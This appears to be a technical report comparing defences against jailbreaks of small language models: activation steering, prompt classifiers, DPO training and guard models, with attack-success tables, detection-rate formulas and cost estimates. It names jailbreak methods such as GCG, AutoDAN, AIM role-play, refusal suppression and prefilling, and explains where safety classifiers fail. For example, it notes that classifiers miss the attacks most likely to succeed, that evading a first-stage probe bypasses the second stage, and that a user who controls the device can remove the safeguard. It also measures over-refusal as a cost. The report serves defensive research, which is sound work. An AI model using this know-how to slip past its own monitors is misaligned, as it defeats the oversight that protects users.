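Gao and colleagues say that values near the mean barely change, but this holds only if a × b, the slope of the curve at the mean, is close to 1. Their search for good settings starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5, where a value of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05.

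The search tries many combinations of layers and settings, guided by earlier results. Its score is weighted 80% on the share of attacks refused and 20% on leaving layers untouched. On Vicuna-7B, it mostly chose layers 5 and 12. The defence applies the same rule to every prompt and does not try to detect jailbreaks.

Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate above 98%, with less than 2% loss of general ability. The table shows their main results on 50 AdvBench requests, converted to ASR in per cent.

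| Attack | Llama-2-7B, no defence | Llama-2-7B, defended | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 2 | 0 | 94 | 56 |
| PAIR | 28 | 8 | 70 | 24 |
| DeepInception | 26 | 0 | 90 | 42 |
| Mean | 26.5 | 2.0 | 87.5 | 30.5 |

The headline figure fits the results on Llama-2, where defence success averages 98.0% over the four attacks, or 98.4% with plain requests included. On Vicuna-7B, defence success averages only 69.5%. In a larger test on all of AdvBench, Gao and colleagues report an average of 86.5%, but the defence stopped only 20.8% of AutoDAN prompts.

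The tuning data probably explain part of this pattern. The search used only prompts with a GCG suffix, and GCG is the only attack that the defence stopped completely on both models. The results for Qwen1.5-0.5B look similar. ASR under AutoDAN fell only from 86% to 64%, while defence success against GCG was 98.74% according to the main text and 89.74% in the appendix.

The scoring is also crude, because Gao and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the reply contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry" or "I apologize". A reply that apologises and then complies would count as a success for the defence.

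The claim about general ability has better support. On 1,000 varied instructions, Vicuna-7B's average quality score rose from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. But the tests did not include harmless questions with alarming words, where over-refusal is most likely.

Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Vicuna to its limited safety training, which leaves the region for harmful prompts poorly defined. Methods that add a refusal vector also depend on safety training, since they can only strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. Steering may therefore be least effective on the small models that need protection most, those that answer most harmful questions when asked directly.

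## Do classifiers protect better than steering?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a stand-alone prompt classifier and a steering defence on the same small model, so they can only be compared indirectly. The most useful data come from Guan and colleagues, who tested three steering methods under matched conditions. If the attacks a classifier misses succeed as often as other attacks, it would have to detect about a quarter of all attacks to match the best of the three. AlphaSteer, which they did not test, has much better published results, and a classifier would have to detect 86% to 97% of attacks to match it.

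### The missing comparison

Mia and colleagues compared GUARD-SLM with seven other defences, none of which steers activations. Their literature review describes *JBShield* (2025), which detects jailbreaks and then steers, but they did not test it. Two studies of steering did not include a classifier that simply blocks the prompt. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with other activation-based defences, and *TERM* (2026) compared its own defence with five steering methods and two that adjust the probabilities of output tokens.

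*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) came closer, testing constant steering, CAST, AlphaSteer and probe-triggered steering on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. However, Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and added a note in November 2026 saying that the experimental results are not supported, so they can't be used to rank these defences.

### Steering compared with preference training

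Guan and colleagues compared contrastive activation addition (CAA), probe-based steering and flow steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's parameters. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, here one safe and one unsafe. For each pair, it minimises

L = −log σ(β(Δ_safe − Δ_unsafe))

where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a scaling factor, here 0.1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the safe answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the unsafe answer's by 10, the loss falls to 0.13.

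All four methods used the same 5,406 pairs. The test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT under two jailbreaks, AIM (the role-play prompt) and refusal suppression. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human reviewer on 98.6% of a sample of 624. Over-refusal is the share of 250 harmless XSTest questions that the model refused or largely avoided answering. The means in the table also include a third model, Qwen2.5-14B. All figures are percentages.

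| Measure and model | No defence | CAA | Probe-based | Flow | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR under AIM, mean of three models | 41.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 30.8 | 2.7 |
| ASR under AIM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 65.2 | 1.3 |
| ASR under AIM, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| ASR under refusal suppression, mean | 28.8 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 19.8 | 1.7 |
| ASR under refusal suppression, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 25.6 | 0.3 |
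| ASR under refusal suppression, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 31.0 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| Over-refusal, mean | 20.5 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| Over-refusal, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 14.8 | 8.8 |

DPO almost eliminated both jailbreaks on the two small models. On Llama, it also slightly reduced over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it left more than two thirds of the harmless questions without a proper answer, so some of its success there probably came from a general tendency not to answer. Flow increased over-refusal on that model almost as much but stopped far fewer attacks.

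Flow beats DPO only when training data are scarce. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, ASR under refusal suppression on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 27.4% with flow and 33.5% with DPO. With 1,000 pairs, DPO was slightly better (24.0% against 26.3%), and with 2,000 it was much better (12.8% against 26.9%).

Fine-tuning can also weaken DPO's protection. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions, as a developer might to adapt a model to a new task. Mean ASR under AIM then rose from 2.7% to 43.6% with DPO, from 30.8% to 60.2% with flow, and from 41.1% to 73.5% with no defence. The effect varied by model, and Llama with DPO still had an ASR of only 2.9% under AIM. With flow, Llama's result depended on the layer steered: fine-tuning raised ASR under AIM from 7.7% to 71.2% at layer 8 but lowered it from 15.3% to 9.9% at layer 16.

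### How accurate would a classifier have to be?

A classifier that blocks prompts doesn't change the model's answers to the prompts it lets through. If those prompts succeed as often as attacks in general, then

residual ASR = (1 − d) × A

where d is the detection rate and A is the ASR without a defence. To match a defence that lowers ASR to S, a classifier needs a detection rate of

d = 1 − S/A

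For AIM, matching flow's mean result requires 1 − 0.308/0.411, or 25% detection. Matching DPO requires 1 − 0.027/0.411, or 93.4%.

A similar rule gives the false-positive rate at which a classifier causes as much over-refusal as another defence. Suppose the model alone fails to answer a share R of harmless prompts. A false positive adds to over-refusal only if the model would have answered, so a false-positive rate of f raises the total to R + f(1 − R). Setting this equal to the other defence's over-refusal, R′, gives

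f = (R′ − R)/(1 − R)

For flow, this is (0.281 − 0.205)/0.795, or about 9.6%. The next table applies both rules to Guan and colleagues' results and to Sheng and colleagues' results for AlphaSteer.

| Defence to match | ASR without it → with it (%) | Detection rate needed | False-positive rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, AIM, three-model mean | 41.1 → 30.8 | 25% | 9.6% |
| DPO, AIM, three-model mean | 41.1 → 2.7 | 93.4% | 9.1% |
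| Flow, AIM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3 → 65.2 | 22% | 30% |
| Flow, refusal suppression, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 → 25.6 | 27% | 30% |
| Flow, AIM, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6 → 15.3 | 8% | 4.5% |
| Flow, refusal suppression, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 14.4 | 52% | 4.5% |
| AlphaSteer, seven attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.6 → 7.3 | 86% | 1.3% |
| AlphaSteer, seven attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 → 2.7 | 97% | 1.6% |

Fomin's linear probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of benign prompts at its stricter threshold. That detection rate would be enough to match every flow result in the table, but it would fall well short of AlphaSteer. GUARD-SLM's detection rates would be high enough to match AlphaSteer on most attacks, but Mia and colleagues measured them only on kinds of attack that were in its training data and reported no false-positive rate.

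AlphaSteer's results come from its designers, and the outside test on Qwen2.5-7B was less favourable. AlphaSteer may therefore be easier to match in practice than its designers' results suggest.

### Do missed prompts succeed as often as the rest?

The rule for ASR depends on an assumption that is often wrong. What matters is the detection rate among attacks that would have succeeded, d_s, and the exact formula is

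residual ASR = (1 − d_s) × A

Suppose 411 of 1,000 attack prompts would succeed and a classifier blocks 250 of the 1,000. If it blocks successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, it prevents about 103 harmful answers and 308 remain. If all 250 blocked attacks would have failed anyway, all 411 harmful answers remain.

In the worst case, every missed prompt succeeds, up to the number that would have succeeded without the classifier. To guarantee that the ASR stays at or below a given percentage, the classifier must miss no more than that percentage of all attacks. Matching flow's 30.8% under AIM would then require detecting 69.2% of attacks instead of 25%, and matching DPO would require detecting 97.3%.

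Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on a small model, Vicuna-7B, suggest that d_s can be much lower than d. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of direct harmful requests but only about 57% of those that would have succeeded. For requests with an adversarial suffix, it blocked 22% overall and 9% of those that would have succeeded. The 57% figure is based on only seven requests, but the difference is in the same direction for both types of request.

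One plausible explanation is that the activations a classifier reads also help determine whether the model refuses. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), ASR on Llama-2-7B correlated strongly with prompts' position along a refusal direction (r = 0.984). The p-value of 0.002 implies only about five data points, so the exact correlation means little. *CodeMimicry* (2026) adds causal evidence by steering a Llama model along the direction between the activations of failed and successful jailbreaks. Steering one way made the model refuse prompts that had succeeded, and steering the other way made it answer prompts that had failed. A classifier that relies on the same direction would tend to miss the attacks most likely to work.

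Prefilling attacks leave the prompt unchanged. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, so the activations at the end of the user's prompt stay the same. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this on four small models, including Qwen-1.5B and Phi-3. Harmful prompts that the models went on to answer had average probe scores of 0.907 to 0.981, compared with 0.044 to 0.122 for benign prompts. A classifier that reads the activation before the prefilled words could catch these attacks if it recognises the request as harmful.

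GUARD-SLM's results don't establish whether classifiers protect better than steering. Its only non-zero attack success rate equals the classifier's miss rate, probably because Mia and colleagues counted each missed attack as successful without generating the model's answer.

### Would a real classifier stay within the false-positive limit?

The 9.6% limit applies to XSTest's harmless questions. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* trained a probe with harmful requests from AdvBench, and the probe wrongly flagged 12% of these harmless questions. That is above the 9.6% limit for the three-model mean but well below the 30% limit for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe was also weak on XSTest's harmful questions, giving them an average score of only 0.49.

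Adding a second collection of harmful requests to the training data raised that average to 0.89, but the false-positive rate on harmless questions rose to 64%. AUROC hardly changed (from 0.79 to 0.78), which suggests that the new data mostly raised all the scores. A higher threshold might undo much of the increase in false positives but would also lower detection again.

Detectors can also flag harmless prompts from ordinary users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, then tested it on benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages that real users sent to a chatbot. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 19.8% of them. MTK, the detector that learns its usual patterns from benign prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

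These rates would be unacceptable for most services, but we can't conclude from them that steering would do better on the same traffic. Guan and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest. Steering every prompt might cause fewer refusals on ToxicChat than the classifiers' false positives do, but still lower the quality of the answers.

### Blocking answers that get past another defence

Guan and colleagues also combined a probe with the defences they had tested. Their system let the model finish its answer, then ran the prompt and answer through Qwen2.5-32B and applied the rolling probe to the larger model's activations. If the probe's score exceeded a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the system replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B as percentages, with ASR averaged over the two jailbreaks.

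| Defence | ASR alone | ASR with blocking | Over-refusal alone | Over-refusal with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Flow, before fine-tuning | 15.7 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning | 50.0 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Flow, after fine-tuning | 63.9 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |

After the harmless fine-tuning, blocking removed about 92% of the harmful answers that got past DPO and 91% of those that got past flow. It removed a smaller share before fine-tuning, when there were fewer to catch. Some of the remaining answers may not have been harmful, because in the human check the judge labelled 2.3% of safe answers as harmful.

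Blocking also helped on a small model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with DPO on a larger and less filtered dataset, had an ASR of 18.5% under AIM and 9.6% under refusal suppression. Blocking lowered these to 2.2% and 3.5%. It did not raise over-refusal on the benign test questions, which was already high at 40.4%.

The researchers also tried responding to an alarm by regenerating the answer with flow steering at about twice the usual strength. This did not help consistently, and at some thresholds it raised ASR. As a third option, they had the model rewrite the flagged answer safely. On the fine-tuned 14B model with DPO, rewriting lowered ASR as much as blocking did, and over-refusal was 12.0% with rewriting and 12.4% with blocking, a difference of one question in 250. Rewriting was less dependable across models, so a fixed refusal is the safer choice for a small model.

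These results are encouraging for blocking but provide little evidence about GUARD-SLM's design. The probe had the finished answer, while GUARD-SLM's classifier has only the prompt. The scoring was also done by a 32-billion-parameter model, not by a small model filtering its own prompts. Fine-tuning the 14B model left the scoring model unchanged, but it can change the 14B model's own activations, so a classifier that uses those activations might need retraining. The tables include no result for blocking on a model without DPO or flow, so they do not show what blocking alone would achieve.

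### How the two defences fail

A blocking classifier either withholds the model's answer or leaves it unchanged. It can therefore reduce performance in mathematics or general knowledge only by flagging harmless prompts, which leaves the user with no answer. If it misses an attack, the model responds as it would without a defence.

Steering changes every answer it is applied to, and it can make answers worse without causing a refusal, as with Flow's effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B's general knowledge. An operator can log the prompts a classifier blocks and review them for mistakes, but that log wouldn't show slightly worse answers, so finding them requires regular tests of the model's abilities.

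*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) points out that a stronger refusal vector makes refusal more likely on any input, including harmless ones. A classifier's threshold involves a similar trade-off, but an operator can adjust it using stored scores, without generating new answers.

Constant steering has one structural advantage over classifiers, in that it has no detector to evade. Mitra argues that any defence that intervenes only when an activation looks unlike benign ones will miss an attack that makes the activation look benign. This follows almost by definition, so it doesn't depend on the unsupported experiments. It applies to both GUARD-SLM's classifier and CAST. Constant steering still pushes the model towards refusal on such a prompt, though the push may be too weak to change the answer.

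Resending a blocked prompt will not normally get it past a classifier, because the same prompt produces the same activation and therefore the same verdict. If a steered model samples its answers at random, however, each attempt is another chance of a harmful answer. An attacker who rewrites the prompt each time can try to beat either defence.

A blocking classifier therefore suits an operator who needs unflagged answers to stay unchanged, for example in a coding or mathematics tool, and who has varied benign prompts for setting the threshold. It also suits models with weak safety training, because it returns a fixed refusal text and doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Steering is more suitable when losing an answer completely would be worse than altering it slightly, and when the model already refuses plain harmful requests reliably. It can also help a developer who has only a few hundred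 good training pairs. A developer with thousands of pairs and the means to retrain the model should probably try DPO first, then recheck the model's protection after every later round of fine-tuning.

This comparison may not matter much if the attacker controls the device, because they can run the model with their own software and leave out the classifier or the steering step. DPO is harder to remove because its effects are in the model's parameters, but further training can weaken them.

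### Should a classifier trigger steering?

A classifier could also trigger steering instead of a fixed refusal. Most harmless prompts would then get unaltered answers, and any flagged by mistake might still get a usable answer. CAST and JBShield both work this way. JBShield flags a prompt only if its activations match both a "toxic" concept and a "jailbreak" concept. It then subtracts the jailbreak concept's vector and adds the toxic concept's vector to make the harm more apparent to the model.

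The benefit depends on what steering does to the flagged prompts. Let r be the share of flagged, otherwise successful attacks that steering stops, and q the share of flagged harmless prompts that it makes the model refuse. Then

residual ASR = A × (1 − d_s × r)

added over-refusal = f × q × (1 − R)

Blocking is the case where r and q are both 1, so steering with the same classifier can't achieve a lower ASR. It can only make false positives less disruptive.

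Flow stops about a quarter of successful AIM attacks on average, so r is about 0.25. Even if a perfect classifier triggered flow, ASR under AIM would still be 30.8%, the same as when flow runs on every prompt. Using that classifier to block prompts instead would reduce ASR to zero.

A strong refusal vector has the opposite problem. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the plain vector stopped every attack, so r was 1. But it made Llama-3.1-8B refuse about 96% of the harmless questions it would otherwise have answered, which is almost the same as blocking them. This share, q, was only about 26% on Qwen2.5-7B. With a false-positive rate of 10%, triggered steering on Qwen would add about 2.5 percentage points of over-refusal instead of nearly 10. However, many of the other flagged prompts would get poor answers, since Qwen solved only 1% of the mathematics problems with the same vector.

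The best candidates for triggered steering are therefore methods that stop most attacks but have little effect on harmless prompts, such as AlphaSteer and AdaSteer. Both already adjust the steering strength for each prompt, so a separate classifier would mainly protect harmless prompts from the small changes these methods still make. It would also add a new way to fail, because any attack the classifier missed would get no steering.

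*SafeSwitch* (2025) improves the trigger by training one small neural network to predict whether an instruction is harmful and another to predict whether the model will comply, then combining the two predictions. If it predicts an unsafe answer, it replaces the model's final output layer with a version fine-tuned on refusals that include explanations. Predicting compliance lets it avoid intervening when the model would refuse a harmful request anyway, whereas ordinary prompt classifiers often block attacks that would have failed.

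*CounterSteer* (2026) tested a probe-triggered defence and constant steering against prompt injection in the same setup. The triggered defence, AGRI, used a probe to decide when to insert a passage of reasoning before the model continued. Adaptive attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 14.3% of the time with AGRI and 17.5% with CounterSteer's constant vector, although AGRI made the model process about ten times as much text. The result shows that a triggered defence can compete with constant steering, but AGRI does not steer activations, and gpt-oss-20b is more than twice the size of the largest model this report counts as small.

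A practical first step for an operator who already has a classifier is to run it with blocking and save the flagged prompts. If many are harmless, the operator can rerun the harmless ones with steering and check whether the answers are good enough to use.

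## What does it cost to run, and when is a separate guard model better?

A token-activation classifier adds almost no computation to running a small model, and mainly needs extra memory to store its examples. A guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can need more memory and computation than the small model it protects. But it doesn't need access to the protected model's activations or retraining when that model changes, and some guard models let the operator change the policy by rewriting a question in the prompt.

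### GUARD-SLM's 0.43 seconds

Mia and colleagues report the average time per prompt for GUARD-SLM and the seven defences they compared it with.

| Defence | Added tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD-SLM | 0 | 0.43 s |
| Self-reminder | 44 | 1.12 s |
| In-context defence | 805 | 1.13 s |
| Goal prioritisation | 202 | 3.18 s |
| Aligner | 42 | 4.90 s |
| Self-evaluation | 51 | 8.24 s |
| RA-LLM | Extra copies of the prompt | 12.45 s |
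| SmoothLLM | Extra copies of the prompt | 38.07 s |

The study doesn't specify which prompts or which GPU were used for the timing. The 0.43 seconds probably comes from blocked prompts, for which the model generates nothing. To generate one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's parameters, about 13.5 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B at 16 bits each. The fastest GPU in the study, an H100, needs at least 4 milliseconds for this. At that speed it could generate only about 100 tokens in 0.43 seconds, while the study's settings allow answers of up to 512 tokens. Ordinary software is several times slower.

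A blocked prompt takes 0.43 seconds, which is rather slow. One pass over 512 tokens should take a tenth of a second or less on this hardware, so the classifier or other software overhead may account for most of the time.

The times for the other defences also seem to depend mostly on how much text the model writes. In-context defence adds 761 more tokens to the prompt than self-reminder, yet takes only 0.01 seconds longer. If both were timed on attacks, the model probably gave short refusals with both. On a benign prompt with a long answer, GUARD-SLM would probably take about as long as either defence. It should still be much faster than SmoothLLM, which generates several answers.

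Mia and colleagues say that GUARD-SLM adds no inference overhead, but the table doesn't include a time for the undefended model. To test the claim, they would need to time the same benign prompts with and without the classifier, preferably on a laptop or phone. They present the method as suitable for devices with limited resources, but they list only workstation and data-centre GPUs.

### The classifier's own memory and computation

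GUARD-SLM's support vector machine (SVM) compares each new activation with its stored examples. Mia and colleagues don't report how many it stores. If it stored 5,000 on Llama-2-7B, where each example has 4,096 numbers, they would take up about 82 megabytes at 4 bytes per number.

The classifier needs the squared distance to each example, which can be written as

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v

The program can calculate every ‖v‖² in advance, so each comparison takes about 4,096 multiply-adds, and all the comparisons for a prompt take about 20 million. A forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 7 billion multiply-adds per token, or 700 billion for a 100-token prompt.

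A linear probe is much smaller than GUARD-SLM's classifier because it needs only one weight per number in the activation. A linear SVM can be just as small, since its weighted sum over stored examples, Σ αᵢyᵢ(vᵢ·u), equals (Σ αᵢyᵢvᵢ)·u. The developer can compute the weighted sum of the examples once, keep the resulting vector and discard the examples. GUARD-SLM has to keep its stored examples because the exponential in its kernel prevents them from being combined this way.

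The table repeats the calculation for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,536 numbers per activation, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also shows an upper limit, in which the SVM stores all 94,320 prompts in the GUARD-SLM training data.

| Model and classifier | Memory | Multiply-adds per prompt | Share of a 100-token forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, linear probe | 16 KB | 4,096 | Practically zero |
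| 7B, SVM with 5,000 examples | 82 MB | 20 million | 0.003% |
| 7B, SVM with 94,320 examples | 1.5 GB | 386 million | 0.06% |
| 1.5B, linear probe | 6 KB | 1,536 | Practically zero |
| 1.5B, SVM with 5,000 examples | 31 MB | 7.7 million | 0.005% |
| 1.5B, SVM with 94,320 examples | 580 MB | 145 million | 0.1% |

The computation is negligible in every case, but the memory may not be. At 4 bits per parameter, the 1.5B model takes only 750 megabytes. Mia and colleagues apparently used scikit-learn, which normally stores 8 bytes per number. That would double the memory figures for the SVM. The SVM probably stores far fewer examples than the upper limit, because the classes separate easily. A developer should check the number in the trained classifier before putting it on a phone.

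### Anthropic's test of cheap monitors

The best evidence on how much accuracy cheap classifiers lose comes from much larger models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. The goal was to make filtering cheaper, because screening the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to Sonnet's running cost.

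The classifiers' training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were requests for information about biological weapons, and half were harmless. A program altered the prompts using jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated prompts, some with alterations absent from the training data, and 2,500 that human testers had used successfully against another model. The harmless test prompts included some from OR-Bench, which tend to cause false alarms.

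The researchers scored each classifier by its detection rate at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most in practice. The table shows the extra computation as a percentage of what the protected model (the "policy model") already does.

| Classifier | Assumed extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |
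| Linear probe with smoothed token scores | 0.1% | Between dedicated classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the probe with smoothed scores |
| Copy of the policy model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | Close to a dedicated classifier costing 25% |

The compute figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. In their summary, Cunningham and colleagues describe linear probes as comparable to a classifier 2% of the policy model's size. They warn that longer training could improve the small dedicated classifiers and change the comparison.

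None of the classifiers faced an adaptive attacker. The human testers had attacked different models without knowing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues say direct attacks might affect probes more than separate classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

### Would a probe on a small model do as well?

The 2% figure is less impressive for a small model because, even if the ratio held, a very small text classifier could match the probe. For a policy model with 200 billion parameters (an invented figure), a classifier 2% of its size would have 4 billion, as many as some current guard models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it would have 140 million, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 30 million.

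The ratio might also be worse because a probe can use only the information in the model's activations. A larger model's activations generally capture more, such as the meaning of an encoded request. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Their partly retrained classifiers did worse than fully trained ones on data like the training set, but equally well on the unfamiliar test prompts. The researchers suggest that building on a larger model helps a classifier generalise.

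Other evidence on model size is mixed. Fomin's probes generalised worst on the two smallest models, but SIREN did about as well on its smallest model as on its largest. Anthropic's classifiers also had only one topic to detect, while a general jailbreak filter has to cover many. A developer should therefore compare a probe with a small text classifier on the model they intend to release.

### Running an expensive check only when needed

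Cunningham and colleagues also tested two-stage filtering. A cheap classifier scores every prompt, and an expensive one checks only those above a threshold. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. Their second check was a classifier as large as the policy model, so c₂ was 100%. If a probe costs 0.1% and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1%, about one twentieth of the cost of checking everything.

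In tests, this arrangement cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The best first stages were the probe with smoothed scores and the retrained last layer. Some combinations did slightly better than the second classifier alone. The researchers think the two classifiers make different mistakes, so the first clears some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

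However, a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. If the probe catches 90% of attacks and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. An attacker who can reliably evade the probe doesn't have to evade the stronger classifier. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to send many harmless prompts to the second stage, which is practical as long as c₂ is not too high.

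### What current guard models offer

Recent guard models are small enough to consider for some devices. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Its input contains the text to check and a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model processes this input once and gives a score

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

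where z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token. This equals σ(z_yes − z_no), and both raw scores are weighted sums of the last token's final activation. Shieldstral's output is therefore mathematically a linear probe on the last token. The difference is that training has adapted the model so that this token carries the verdict.

Before safety training, the 3-billion-parameter model detected no violations on a validation set of detailed policy questions. Training on public safety data raised F1 to 61.1%, and adding generated examples raised it to 84.4%. The full training set has about 54.1 million samples, more than 500 times as many as GUARD-SLM's.

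*Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* (The Decoder) gives average F1 scores on text benchmarks of 84.9% for both Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69.1% for LlamaGuard-4-12B. These averages cover prompts and answers, and many of the benchmarks contain few or no jailbreaks, so the scores can't be compared with GUARD-SLM's detection rates. F1 alone also does not give a false-positive rate.

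*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes four guard models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They target threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection, jailbreaks, malicious code and misuse of tools. Their categories don't cover violence or drugs, so the models don't replace a general harm filter.

The models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In a faster mode, small classifiers called heads read the frozen model's internal vectors and respond in 45–57 milliseconds. This mode is close to a token-activation classifier attached to a guard model instead of the model that answers the user.

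The speed and the main accuracy results come from different modes. All four models reach an F1 of at least 94% on the developers' own benchmarks, but the chart comparing them with rivals uses the slower reasoning mode. On examples adapted from five public datasets, the 9-billion-parameter model reaches 91.29%. For an operator who needs a verdict in 50 milliseconds, the relevant figure is the accuracy of the heads.

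### Why "760,000 times" can mislead

Guan and colleagues estimate that the guard model Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a rolling probe. The probe reads activations that the protected model has already computed, while the guard has to process the text itself. For a text of L tokens, they use approximately

guard: 2PL operations

rolling probe: 2LH + 2L operations

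where P is the number of parameters in the guard and H is the number of values in each activation. The text length cancels out if both read the same text, leaving a ratio of P/(H + 1). With 4 billion parameters and activations of 5,120 numbers, this is about 780,000, close to their estimate.

The ratio of guard to probe computation is so large because a probe needs almost none. Whether a guard is practical depends instead on the size of the model it protects. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a 4-billion-parameter guard monitored a 32-billion-parameter model, so the guard needed about one eighth as much computation as the model to read the same text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same guard would need 2.7 times as much computation as the model, although the guard-to-probe ratio would still be in the millions.

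The probe loses this advantage if it reads a different model's activations, as in Guan and colleagues' tests on small models. The extra forward pass then takes about as much compute as running a guard model of the same size.

### When the guard is as large as the model

On a laptop or phone, memory is often the tighter limit. The next table assumes 4 bits per parameter for both the protected model and the guard, and an SVM with 5,000 examples.

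| Protected model | Added safeguard | Extra memory | Compared with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (3.5 GB) | SVM | 82 MB | 2% |
| 7B (3.5 GB) | 0.8B guard | 0.4 GB | 11% |
| 7B (3.5 GB) | 3B guard | 1.5 GB | 43% |
| 1.5B (0.75 GB) | SVM | 31 MB | 4% |
| 1.5B (0.75 GB) | 0.8B guard | 0.4 GB | 53% |
| 1.5B (0.75 GB) | 3B guard | 1.5 GB | 200% |

The guards' percentages also roughly apply to the extra computation for reading a prompt, since memory and computation both grow with the number of parameters. The percentage is smaller when the answer is long. For a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needs about 600 billion multiply-adds. A 3-billion-parameter guard that reads only the prompt needs 300 billion, so it adds 50%. It adds less than 50% to the waiting time, because it can process the whole prompt at once while the protected model writes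 its answer one token at a time.

A laptop running a 7-billion-parameter model can reasonably run a 0.8-billion-parameter guard too, and perhaps a larger one. A 3-billion-parameter guard is hard to justify for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Together they take up 2.25 gigabytes, which could instead hold a single 4.5-billion-parameter model that might answer better and more reliably refuse harmful requests made without a jailbreak. Larger models don't always resist jailbreaks better, so the developer would have to test both arrangements.

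Two-stage filtering could save computation here too. If a probe sent 5% of harmless prompts to the 3-billion-parameter guard, the average extra computation for reading prompts would fall from 200% to about 10%. The guard could stay in storage until needed, though loading 1.5 gigabytes would delay the answer to every flagged prompt.

Retraining a copy of the last layer, which worked well in Anthropic's tests, might be a better compromise. One layer of Llama-2-7B has about 200 million parameters, or 100 megabytes at 4 bits, and takes about 3% of the computation of a forward pass. This design is worth testing on a 7-billion-parameter model.

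### Access, updates and changes of policy

A token-activation classifier needs software that exposes the model's activations. Developers who run an open model can usually arrange this, but those using a hosted service that returns only text cannot. They can use a guard model instead, because it needs only the text.

The classifier also depends on the exact model. Compressing the parameters changes the activations, just as fine-tuning can. Mia and colleagues extracted activations at 16 bits on GPUs, so anyone who runs a 4-bit version should at least test the classifier again. Retraining it does not take much compute. If the 94,320 training prompts averaged 200 tokens, one A100 could probably recompute the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model in about an hour. Checking the new threshold against varied benign prompts would take more work.

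A guard model can stay the same when the protected model changes. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, applies this idea to the whole system by keeping moderation rules and other safety settings outside the model. An operator can then change the rules without retraining, or replace the model without redesigning the checks. The operator should still retest the system after replacing the model, because the new one may comply with attacks that the old one refused.

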